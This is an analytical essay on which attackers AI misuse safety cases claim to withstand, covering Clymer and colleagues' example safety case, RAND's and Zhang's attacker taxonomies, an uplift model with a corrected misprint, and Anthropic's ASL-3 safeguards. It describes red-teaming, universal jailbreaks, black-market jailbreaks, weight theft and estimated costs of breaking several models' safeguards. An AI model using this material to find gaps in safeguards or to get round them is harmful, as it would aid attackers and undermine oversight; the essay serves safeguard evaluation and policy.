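# Which attackers an AI misuse safety case claims to withstand

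## Misuse safety cases and the attackers they name

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers, health services and offshore energy operators followed. Since 2024, the idea has attracted wide interest in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

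A misuse safety case addresses the risk that a person or group will deliberately use a model to cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material among these harms. To guard against such use, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), monitor accounts and ban some of them. The safety case is the argument that these measures keep the risk acceptably low.

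How low the risk of misuse is depends on the attacker. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups have used them in day-to-day operations, and states have used them to attack computer networks. A measure that stops a lone actor may do nothing against a state. So every misuse safety case covers some attacker classes, which are groups of possible attackers defined by skill, knowledge, organisation, money, equipment and time. An attacker is in scope if the safety case includes a claim to withstand them, out of scope if it explicitly excludes them, and unaddressed if it never mentions them. Leaving an attacker unaddressed is usually worse than ruling them out of scope, because it means nobody has decided anything about them.

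### Why misuse strains a method made for accidents

Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, or potential sources of harm. They estimate the risk from each hazard by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, then remove the hazard or reduce the risk. Some risk always remains. For example, a nuclear plant carries some chance of a radiological spill however well its operators run it. A named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept this residual risk. Under British practice, the owner should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

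Safety cases work best when the hazard does not adapt to the safeguards. Aircraft engineers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, and the result carries over into service because birds do not aim for the weakest blade. A capable attacker looks for the weakest point and will take the one route left open if safeguards close ninety-nine out of a hundred. A reviewer therefore learns very little from the safeguards' average performance.

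Attackers also learn from each other. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that release exposes a model to far more people than any test did. Some of them will look for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse) out of curiosity and publish what they find, and a malicious user can then use a method without having to develop it. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an attacker whom one model turns away may look for another that helps, so a sound safety case for one model covers only the risk that model adds.

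The chance that a safeguard fails depends on who is trying to get past it. The same classifier could stop a user who gives up after rephrasing a question ten times, while a specialist could bypass it in an afternoon. "Safe" therefore has a definite meaning only when the safety case specifies the attacker.

A safety case can cover misuse. The standard definition, which comes from the British Ministry of Defence, asks for safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", and the likely attackers are part of a model's operating environment. Feakins and colleagues observe, however, that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, and they think safety engineers would be surprised by some of what AI researchers now do under the name "safety case". In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute advises developers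 to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. It calls it only "valuable" to add the threat actors considered and the assumptions made, although the whole argument depends on them.

### Where the limit can sit

Suppose that a developer has evidence only about people without training in biology. The restriction can enter the written argument at several points. These sentences are invented:

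- In the top claim: "Safeguards keep the added risk from people without biology training below the threshold."
- In a definition: "A misuse attempt is an attempt by a person without biology training."
- In an assumption: "We assume that attackers have no biology training."
- In a supporting claim: "Trained biologists gain no dangerous help from the model, so only untrained people matter."
- Nowhere: "Safeguards keep the added risk of misuse below the threshold."

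All five rest on the same evidence but give readers quite different impressions. A limit in the top claim is obvious. If the limit is in a definition, the top claim sounds universal, and only readers who check the glossary will learn that it isn't. An assumption is at least visible, though the developer has not defended it. Some assumptions overestimate the risk, such as assuming that every attacker is as skilled as the developer's own testers. The one in the list underestimates it, because it leaves the more dangerous people out of the calculation.

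The supporting claim is the only version a reviewer can test. If trained biologists gain dangerous help from the model, the top claim fails. This makes the supporting claim the easiest of the five to refute, but also the most useful, because if it holds up, the developer can justifiably draw the broader conclusion.

A safety case that doesn't state a limit on the attackers it covers still has one, because its evidence is limited. If hired testers fail to break the safeguards, this shows only that people with their skill, time and pay could not do it. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more generally for presenting a model as safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. This criticism applies more strongly to misuse, since someone more capable than the testers may well be looking for flaws.

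Real documents mix these placements. Clymer and colleagues construct a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant, and their top claim, that the assistant does not add more than a threshold amount of risk, mentions no attacker. In the paper's summary, the first supporting claim is that the assistant can add risk only by helping novices make misuse attempts along one particular path. The fuller version later in the paper keeps the path but omits the novices. The glossary restricts the attacker further. It defines a novice as an individual with little to no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a "misuse attempt" as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. By these definitions, a trained virologist cannot make a misuse attempt, and neither can a novice who finishes in ten days. To rule out the faster novice, the paper relies on a separate assumption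 that no novice would succeed that quickly. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their listed assumptions are false, but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative.

A reader needs the whole document to find limits scattered like this. Companies that build products on a frontier model would have good reason to want it, because they are exposed to any risks the safety case doesn't cover. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not currently give their customers safety cases for the models they supply.

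### Limits by attacker, by method and by harm

The supporting claim in the summary by Clymer and colleagues covers only novices who use one route ("pathway Y") to cause one kind of harm ("class X"). Developers can also apply each of these three restrictions alone, and their effects differ.

A limit by attacker identifies who could still do damage, which is presumably what the public cares about. It also makes it possible to discuss the residual risk in terms of how many people fall outside the limit and what they would do. The limit is hard to check, though, because a developer sees an account and its requests and seldom knows whether the user has a doctorate.

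Testers can check a claim limited by attack method much more directly. A developer might claim that safeguards hold against anyone who types cleverly worded prompts, and make no claim about someone who retrains the model. Testers can try the prompts themselves, but the results don't show which attackers can retrain the model, so another part of the argument has to establish that. Blocking one method also doesn't stop an attacker who has several. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that where many routes lead to harm, it is hard to assemble a set of test requests that represents them all. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. If attackers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get it with the rest.

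Limiting a safety case by the size of the harm also limits which attackers it covers. Feakins and colleagues report that an earlier framework, which Clymer wrote with other colleagues, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A safety case built on that threshold doesn't cover a lone actor planning a shooting, even if it describes lone actors carefully. There may be good reasons to concentrate on the largest harms, but someone has to choose the threshold, and Feakins and colleagues ask who that should be.

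### Misuse of the service and theft of the weights

An attacker can get hold of a closed model's abilities in two ways, either by getting past the safeguards on the developer's service or by stealing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and running a private copy without safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief with the weights would need little more than the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

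Documents usually address either theft of a model's weights or misuse of the model, but not both. RAND covered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights and left misuse of the legitimate service to others. The AI Security Institute covers misuse and excludes security measures against theft. Neither choice is wrong, but a misuse safety case that excludes theft holds only as long as the weights stay with the developer.

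The two limits need not match. Google DeepMind gives a reason to keep them separate in its safety framework, arguing that the people who would gain most uplift towards chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Uplift means the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm, or in the harm caused, that is due to the model. The argument is sensible for an attacker acting alone, but it applies less once someone else has stolen the model. A novice can use a leaked model without having to steal it, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

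A single company may also protect different assets from theft by different attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that protects its weights against leading state-sponsored groups but its research know-how only against individual professional hackers. The distinction between misuse and theft disappears for open-weight models, because anyone may download the weights and can then remove the safeguards.

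### RAND's five tiers

If a safety case is to name its attackers, it needs a vocabulary for them. RAND drew up the best-known one after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, each of which includes everything that the categories below it can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

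| Tier | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
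| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover from a state | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

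The tiers classify operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. Skilled hackers who launch untargeted attacks belong in the second tier or even the first, regardless of what they could do if they concentrated on one victim. The third tier includes both a disgruntled researcher with a staff pass and a criminal syndicate, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

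RAND acknowledged that attackers vary in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure, and that a single scale hides these differences. But a scale lets a developer state a limit in a few words ("up to tier 3"), and a reader can look up the definition. Nuclear regulators get a similar benefit from the design basis threat, a written description of the attacker that a site must be able to defend itself against.

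### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy, from a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws distinctions between attackers that RAND does not. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication (meaning skill with AI models), prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Operational infrastructure has four tiers, and each of the other attributes has five. The boundaries between the financial tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, the attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million.

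Zhang works through two examples. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate who acts alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five seeking quick money from cyberattacks.

| Attribute | Lone graduate | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5: runs own copy of a model | 3 of 5: builds tools and workflows around models |
| Domain knowledge | 3 of 5: some specific expertise | 2 of 5: knows concepts, can follow protocols |
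| Organisation | 1 of 5: alone | 2 of 5: a few people, informal leadership |
| Infrastructure | 2 of 4: institutional access | 3 of 4: own purpose-built equipment |
| Money | 1 of 5: under $1,000 | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | 4 of 5: one to six months | 2 of 5: one day to a week |

The codes do not entirely match their descriptions. Zhang describes the graduate as having little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which would be the lowest tier of technical sophistication, and says the criminals rent infrastructure that the code treats as their own. If the scheme's inventor misapplies it, reviewers at different companies will probably disagree about how to apply it too. Still, because the codes are explicit, these mistakes are easy to find.

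On RAND's scale the graduate is a tier 1 attacker, even with months available, because they work alone with almost no money and no background in computer security. The criminals are harder to place, because their budget reaches into tier 3 but their week of effort falls short of tier 2. Either way they rank above the graduate, which is right for judging who might steal a model's weights. For a biological weapon the order should be reversed, because the graduate has the training, the laboratory and the patience. RAND designed its scale for theft, and a misuse safety case that used it for biology would put one of its more worrying attackers at the bottom.

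The two also need different evidence. Zhang suggests testing the graduate's case with doctoral or postdoctoral researchers and long planning tasks, and the criminals' case with repeated sessions that measure how far the model fills gaps in knowledge. A developer would learn little about the graduate from tests on second-year undergraduates.

The scheme is so detailed that it allows 12,500 different profiles, and no developer will make a separate argument for each. Zhang permits ranges, so a developer could instead claim to withstand attackers up to the third tier on every attribute. The graduate would then be out of scope based on time alone.

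A single label does not specify an attacker's resources. In Zhang's survey of twelve developers' policies, "well-resourced" is one of the terms that appear without further explanation. RAND uses it for terrorist organisations in a tier with a budget of up to $1 million, while Google DeepMind uses it for state actors, whose budgets on RAND's scale run as high as $1 billion. Aum Shinrikyo spent far more than $1 million but was not a state. A reader who learns only that the safeguards hold against all but "well-resourced" attackers also cannot tell whether the claim covers the graduate, who has less than $1,000 and the use of a university laboratory.

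## A worked safety case that covers only novices

In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published an illustrative safety case for an imaginary developer. They come from the AI Security Institute, MIT and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS. Their attacker is a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The case starts with red-team results (the records of people hired to break the safeguards) and ends with an estimate of annual harm. Because it sets out each step, a reader can find where it leaves out trained attackers and work out how that might affect the estimate.

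### The tree of claims

The argument is a tree with claim C0 at the top. C0 holds only if C1, C2 and C3 all hold.

| Claim | Content | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in class X above threshold T | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | Only pathway Y could take the added risk above T | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
| C2 | With safeguards and procedures in place, risk through pathway Y stays below T | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 together |
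| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Written procedures |
| C2.2 | Safeguard tests give a cautious bound on the risk one month ahead | Red-team results, a separate test of account bans, the uplift model |
| C2.3 | That bound is now below T | The definition of T, according to the authors; in practice, the number that the uplift model produces |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | Written procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them |

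T is an amount of expected harm, for example deaths per year. The safety case leaves T, the kind of harm (X) and the route to it (Y) open, but some of the evidence mentions novices developing pathogens, so the intended example is probably biological.

Nearly all the detail is under C2. C1 has one line of evidence and C3 has two, although those are the claims that must cover capable attackers. The judgement under C3 is reasonable for novices but doubtful for a state, which might steal the weights.

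C2.1 also works better for slow attackers. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the jailbreak. They accept that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A team that has the laboratory, materials and training but is stuck on a single step could do that.

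### What claim C1 has to carry

The summary's version of C1 allows only for help to novices along pathway Y, so it rules out any contribution from trained individuals, teams and states by any route. This is a very strong claim, but if it is true, an argument about novices is enough to establish C0.

In the fuller version in the table, C1 is only the claim that no pathway other than Y could take the risk above the threshold. It covers experts only on those other pathways, so experts who use pathway Y come under C2. But the developer chose the red team, time estimates and account checks under C2 with novices in mind. Neither claim therefore adequately covers experts on pathway Y, unless the reader uses the summary's version of C1 to exclude them.

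C1 and C2 can also both be true while C0 is false, because deaths from different pathways add up. Suppose the threshold is 100 deaths a year, and pathway Y and another pathway each add 60. Neither exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 120. The summary's wording avoids this problem by claiming that everything else adds nothing.

So C1 has to cover every attacker who is not a novice, and the only evidence for it is expert assessment of capability tests. Whether such tests could support C1 depends on who took part in them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led by Amazon in which 527 red teams planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For the biological scenario, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished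 a degree in the field. Their imaginary attacker was a lone actor with $7,500. Even this is not quite the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, who may have four times as much money and no training at all.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out people with more skill. First, such people already know enough to plan an attack, so including them would mix their existing expertise with the model's help and inflate the result. Second, the question under most developers' safety frameworks is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, a group that by definition excludes experts.

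The first reason is weak. The study accounts for existing ability by comparing people who had the model with people who had only a search engine, and the same comparison would work for experts. Someone who can already attempt an attack may still succeed more often with help. The second reason justifies testing non-experts if the framework asks about them, but a developer can't use it to judge how much experts gain. Citing such a study in support of C1 would treat the absence of experts from a test as evidence that experts don't matter.

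Some earlier studies did include experts. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI study, in which 50 experts and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4, and an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts. The first found at most mild uplift, and the second found no significant uplift. Both models are long out of date, and studies this small would miss effects large enough to matter, as the calculation for two classes of attacker shows.

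### Red-teamers who outmatch novices

Claim C2.2.1.4 is that individual red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, have competitive resources and have good reason to try hard. If red-teamers need 200 hours to get a set of harmful requests answered, novices should need at least that long, so the developer can use 200 hours as a cautious estimate for novices.

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an imaginary developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. It drops those who do much worse than their peers, to discourage low effort. Contractors may not hold shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. They can make requests in any order, rephrase them or break them up, and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A public bounty programme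 adds a wider range of people.

For novices this is fairly convincing, although an average doesn't bound the exceptional novice. For experts the evidence fails for several reasons:

- The claim compares red-teamers with novices. A contractor who outmatches a hobbyist may still be worse at evading safeguards than a professional team that works on nothing else.
- The developer matches the red team's resources to those of a novice. It also buys up black-market jailbreaks only if the price is below what a novice might conceivably pay. Anything dearer remains on sale to attackers with more money.
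- The test requests represent what a novice would need to ask. A trained biologist may need only a few answers, can spot a wrong one, and may be able to disguise a question as ordinary research.
- Identity checks make it hard for a banned novice to open another account. A government can issue identity documents.

To cover expert-backed teams, the developer would need a second red team with the relevant scientific training, different test requests and a much larger budget.

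The $30,000 limit also does little to separate the classes. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, tested four models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. That lower bound is less than half of the novice's limit, so the test does not show that any of the four models is beyond a novice's budget. Skill made more difference than money. On Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 methods assembled with expert guidance were universal in at least one field, compared with 63 of 1,000 assembled at random. Biology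 was harder, and the same report records no universal jailbreak in that field for any of the four models, although FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field tested. FAR.AI also cautions that, for attackers without its toolkit, the figures indicate relative costs, not absolute ones. A developer who defines a class of attackers by budget would therefore have to show separately that the budget limits what those attackers can do.

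### The uplift model term by term

The uplift model turns red-team hours into expected harm. It compares a world without the assistant, a world with an unguarded assistant and a world with the assistant as released. The inputs are these:

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Expert estimates |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert estimates |
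| f(t) | How the time that attackers are willing to spend is distributed | Expert estimates |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert estimates |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded assistant | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to the unguarded assistant | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
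| E(r) | Total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | The red team |

The risk with the released assistant is

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral is an average success rate, in which the chance of success for each length of time is weighted by the share of attackers who spend that long. Multiplying this rate by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives expected harm per year.

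The developer cannot observe p_post, the chance of success with the released assistant, so the model derives it from the unguarded version:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

As an invented example, suppose a novice makes three requests a day. Without safeguards, the novice makes the ninetieth request on day 30. If getting 90 requests past the safeguards takes 60 days longer, the novice reaches that point on day 90, with the same chance of success as an unhindered novice on day 30. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying novices, some of whom give up before reaching that point.

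Whether the delay is long enough depends on E(r). Davies (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Novices would presumably take longer than professional testers, but a seven-hour delay would hardly matter to a novice with three months to spare. If one jailbreak then worked for every later request, p_post would be almost the same as p_pre. For safeguards of that strength to reduce risk much, the delay has to recur, which is why Clymer and colleagues include account bans and daily patching of known jailbreaks.

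#### The wrong curve in the printed equation

The model calculates uplift as

U = R(post) − R(none)

For R(none), the risk without any assistant, the paper prints

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

This uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant to calculate the risk in a world that has no assistant. It is almost certainly a misprint. Clymer and colleagues define p_none for exactly this purpose and then never use it in an equation, and their summary describes the first step correctly. The equation should be

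R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

In this model, safeguards can only delay an attacker, so p_post is never higher than p_pre. Anyone who copies the printed formula would therefore calculate an uplift of zero or less, however weak the safeguards are, and every assistant would pass.

A smaller fault remains after this correction. The model assumes that novices keep making the same requests in the same order, however long the safeguards delay them. A real novice who was getting nowhere would abandon the assistant and go back to textbooks and search engines. If p_post falls below p_none for some length of time, the formula subtracts the difference from the total, as if the assistant had hindered those novices. A cautious developer would use the higher of the two curves at each point.

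#### Assumptions that suit novices

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, several of which are sensible for a person working alone but much less so for a team. One is that the attacker aims for a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from more. They suggest three a day for a novice, who has to spend the rest of the time on other work. A team of ten can divide the work and use many more answers.

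Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so the number of attempts and the damage per success (D) are the same with or without it. The assumption about damage may be badly wrong for experts, because a specialist who could already make a weapon might use the assistant to make a more damaging one. Their chance of success would barely change while D rose, and the formula would show no uplift.

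The inputs are uncertain even for novices. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. An agent was used in 23 of them, and none caused 100 or more casualties. If the plots were independent and alike, which they were not, zero attacks of that size in 89 plots would be compatible with any success rate up to about 3%. That range includes both negligible and serious risk, and it is based on all kinds of attackers, not only novices.

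### Adding a second class of attacker

The model can cover experts if the developer runs it once for each attacker class and adds the results. The following example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic simple, replaces each integral with a single average success rate.

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 2 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 10% |
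| Success rate with an unguarded model | 1% | 15% |
| Success rate with safeguards | 0.2% | 14% |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 50 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with an unguarded model | 500 | 3,000 |
| Expected deaths per year with safeguards | 100 | 2,800 |
| **Added deaths per year after safeguards** | **50** | **800** |

Suppose the threshold is 100 added deaths a year. The novice argument passes because novices add 50, but the whole claim fails because the total is 850. A developer who examined only novices could get everything right and still have accounted for only 50 of the 850 deaths, or about 6% of the added risk.

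The safeguards in this example are worth having. They prevent 400 of the 450 deaths that the unguarded model would add through novices, but only 200 of the 1,000 it would add through expert teams. The result for novices therefore doesn't support a claim about all attackers.

A developer who compared ratios would worry more about novices, because the model doubles a novice's chance of success and raises an expert team's by only two fifths. But the increase in expected deaths depends on the difference in percentage points, which is 0.1 for novices and 4 for experts. Gupta and colleagues list several studies that report their results as ratios, including one in which novices were 4.16 times as accurate with a model. Converting such a ratio into risk requires the starting rate, the number of attempts and the damage.

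The expert figures are the least certain. Novices already account for 50 of the 100 permitted deaths, so the verdict depends on whether expert teams add more than 50.

| Expert teams' figures | Their added deaths | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 800 | 850 | Fails |
| Safeguards have no effect on them (15% success) | 1,000 | 1,050 | Fails |
| Success rate of 11% with safeguards | 200 | 250 | Fails |
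| Success rate of 10.25% with safeguards | 50 | 100 | Just passes |
| No gain from the model (10% success) | 0 | 50 | Passes |
| 14% success, but one attempt every eight years | 50 | 100 | Just passes |
| 14% success, but 625 deaths per success | 50 | 100 | Just passes |

With two attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the claim holds only if the model raises experts' success rate by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Safeguards would have to remove 95% of the uplift the unguarded model gives experts, compared with 20% in the original example. If they removed only 20%, expert attacks would have to be sixteen times rarer or less deadly than assumed. Estimates of how often a capable group will attempt a mass-casualty attack could easily be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

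The verdict also changes if C1 is true and experts gain nothing. The 2,000 deaths a year that expert teams cause without AI do not count against the developer, because the threshold applies only to added risk. The argument that experts are already capable is legitimate in this form, but it requires evidence that AI leaves their success rate unchanged. Their existing capability is not enough to show this, because nine in ten of their attempts fail and that rate could still improve.

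A trial could hardly measure the uplift to experts directly. To detect a rise from 10% to 14% by counting successes, it would need about 1,000 expert teams with the model and another 1,000 without, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A rise to 10.25% would take more than 200,000 teams in each group. A study of 30 or 50 experts could therefore find no significant uplift even if the model led to the 800 added deaths in the example. For novices, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take over 20,000 people in each group. Researchers can use far fewer participants if they score plans or laboratory steps instead, but then someone has to judge how much a better score raises the chance of a successful attack. That judgement is presumably the "expert assessment" in C1. It may be the best evidence available, but a developer should publish the reasoning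 and give a range, because 94% of the risk could depend on it.

If T is the limit for all misuse, a novice argument that puts harm just under T leaves little room for harm from other attackers. In the example, the argument would pass if novices added 95 deaths, but experts could then add no more than five. A developer who argues about only one class of attacker should compare the harm from that class with its share of T, and explain how that share was chosen.

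### The limits that the authors state

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution about its results wherever the safety case is sensitive to its details. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also worry that a developer who makes every estimate cautious may end up "crying wolf" and burdening the company for nothing. They leave open the question of harms that take only a few requests, or that an attacker can cause faster than the developer can respond. They also leave out efforts to make society more resilient, such as repairing vulnerable infrastructure, though the model could include these as lower damage or a lower chance of success.

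The paper does not list trained attackers among its limitations. The closest acknowledgement is in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the web page that introduced the paper. There, the AI Security Institute presents the safety case as one pathway among several and expects that some developers will need stricter thresholds or different threat models. A developer adapting the safety case could add "from novices" to C0, which would make the claim narrower and much easier to defend, or keep C0 unchanged and build a second branch like C2 for expert-backed teams.

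*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, sketches something closer to the second option. It proposes combining test results into "safeguard levels", so that a reviewer could judge whether a deployment is adequate against different threat actors. It also recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately, because the same model may come with different safeguards for different customers. Separate reports matter particularly for experts, because GovAI favours giving vetted scientists access to more capable versions, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions. Clymer and colleagues mention university virologists as people who might benefit from such access. A malicious virologist with this access would have little or nothing to jailbreak, so E(r) would be close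 to zero, and the vetting and oversight would be the only safeguards left.

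## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: limits set by method of attack

Clymer and colleagues wrote about an imaginary assistant in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic published the first detailed public argument of this kind for a deployed model, Claude Opus 4. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers misuse of the service, and its companion, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also covers theft of the model's weights. Anthropic does not call either document a safety case, but it credits safety case methods as an inspiration in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the rulebook behind both.

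Version 2.2 of the policy, in force at the launch, tied safeguards to what a model can do. A model reaches its CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. These people have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. They are the novices in Anthropic's argument, and are better educated than those Clymer and colleagues describe. A model that may have reached the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. These rules applied until a new version, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite,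 took effect in February 2026.

Anthropic limited the Deployment Standard by describing how an attack would have to work, not by listing the attackers it covers, as the Security Standard does.

### What "robust" requires

The Deployment Standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous capabilities. Taken literally, this covers anyone who keeps trying. Anthropic acknowledges that several readings are possible and adopts one that requires it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help people acquire and use CBRN weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It rejects stricter readings that would require it to guard every path or stop every attempt.

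Anthropic gives several reasons for these limits. Nobody has real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk. When the company made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the main aim was to end that. The policy also calls for measures in proportion to the risk, and Anthropic thinks a stricter reading would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits.

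This argument therefore has no numerical threshold like the T that Clymer and colleagues use. That is defensible, since most inputs to a numerical model would have been guesses. But without a threshold, nobody can check whether the combined risk from the less likely paths is acceptable. A critic also has little to refute, because "significant" can describe an obstacle that delays an attacker by a week or by a year.

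Anthropic uses a stricter baseline, counting as harm anything that capable AI systems add to the tools attackers had in 2023. It therefore cannot excuse dangerous help just because a rival's model already offers the same.

One of the policy's seven detailed criteria also seems to require more than obstacles. Red-teaming must show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources are highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe. Whether a model passes depends on which attackers Anthropic considers realistic, and the policy does not specify this.

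### Two assumptions about the attack

Anthropic assumes that the attacker:

- needs substantial guidance from the model, in dozens of queries over weeks or months; and
- wants a weapon of the kind that the classifiers are built to block.

Anthropic believes these assumptions are highly likely to capture most of the risk. It bases this on consultations with the advisory firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts at a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

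The first assumption determines what the safeguards have to stop. Building such a weapon takes a long time, often fails, and usually involves at least one bottleneck, so a non-expert would need help repeatedly. A trick that works on only one question would be of little use. The attacker would need what Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak", meaning one that works across many questions without making the answers much worse. Anthropic states in its launch announcement that the ASL-3 measures are not intended to block non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

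An attacker could avoid this problem by getting a good plan from the model in a few days and then working from it for months without further help. Anthropic raises this possibility and says it has no confident view of how likely it is. It "provisionally" excludes such attacks from its primary analysis because it thinks someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice. It says its safeguards also reduce this risk, but it is less sure of this.

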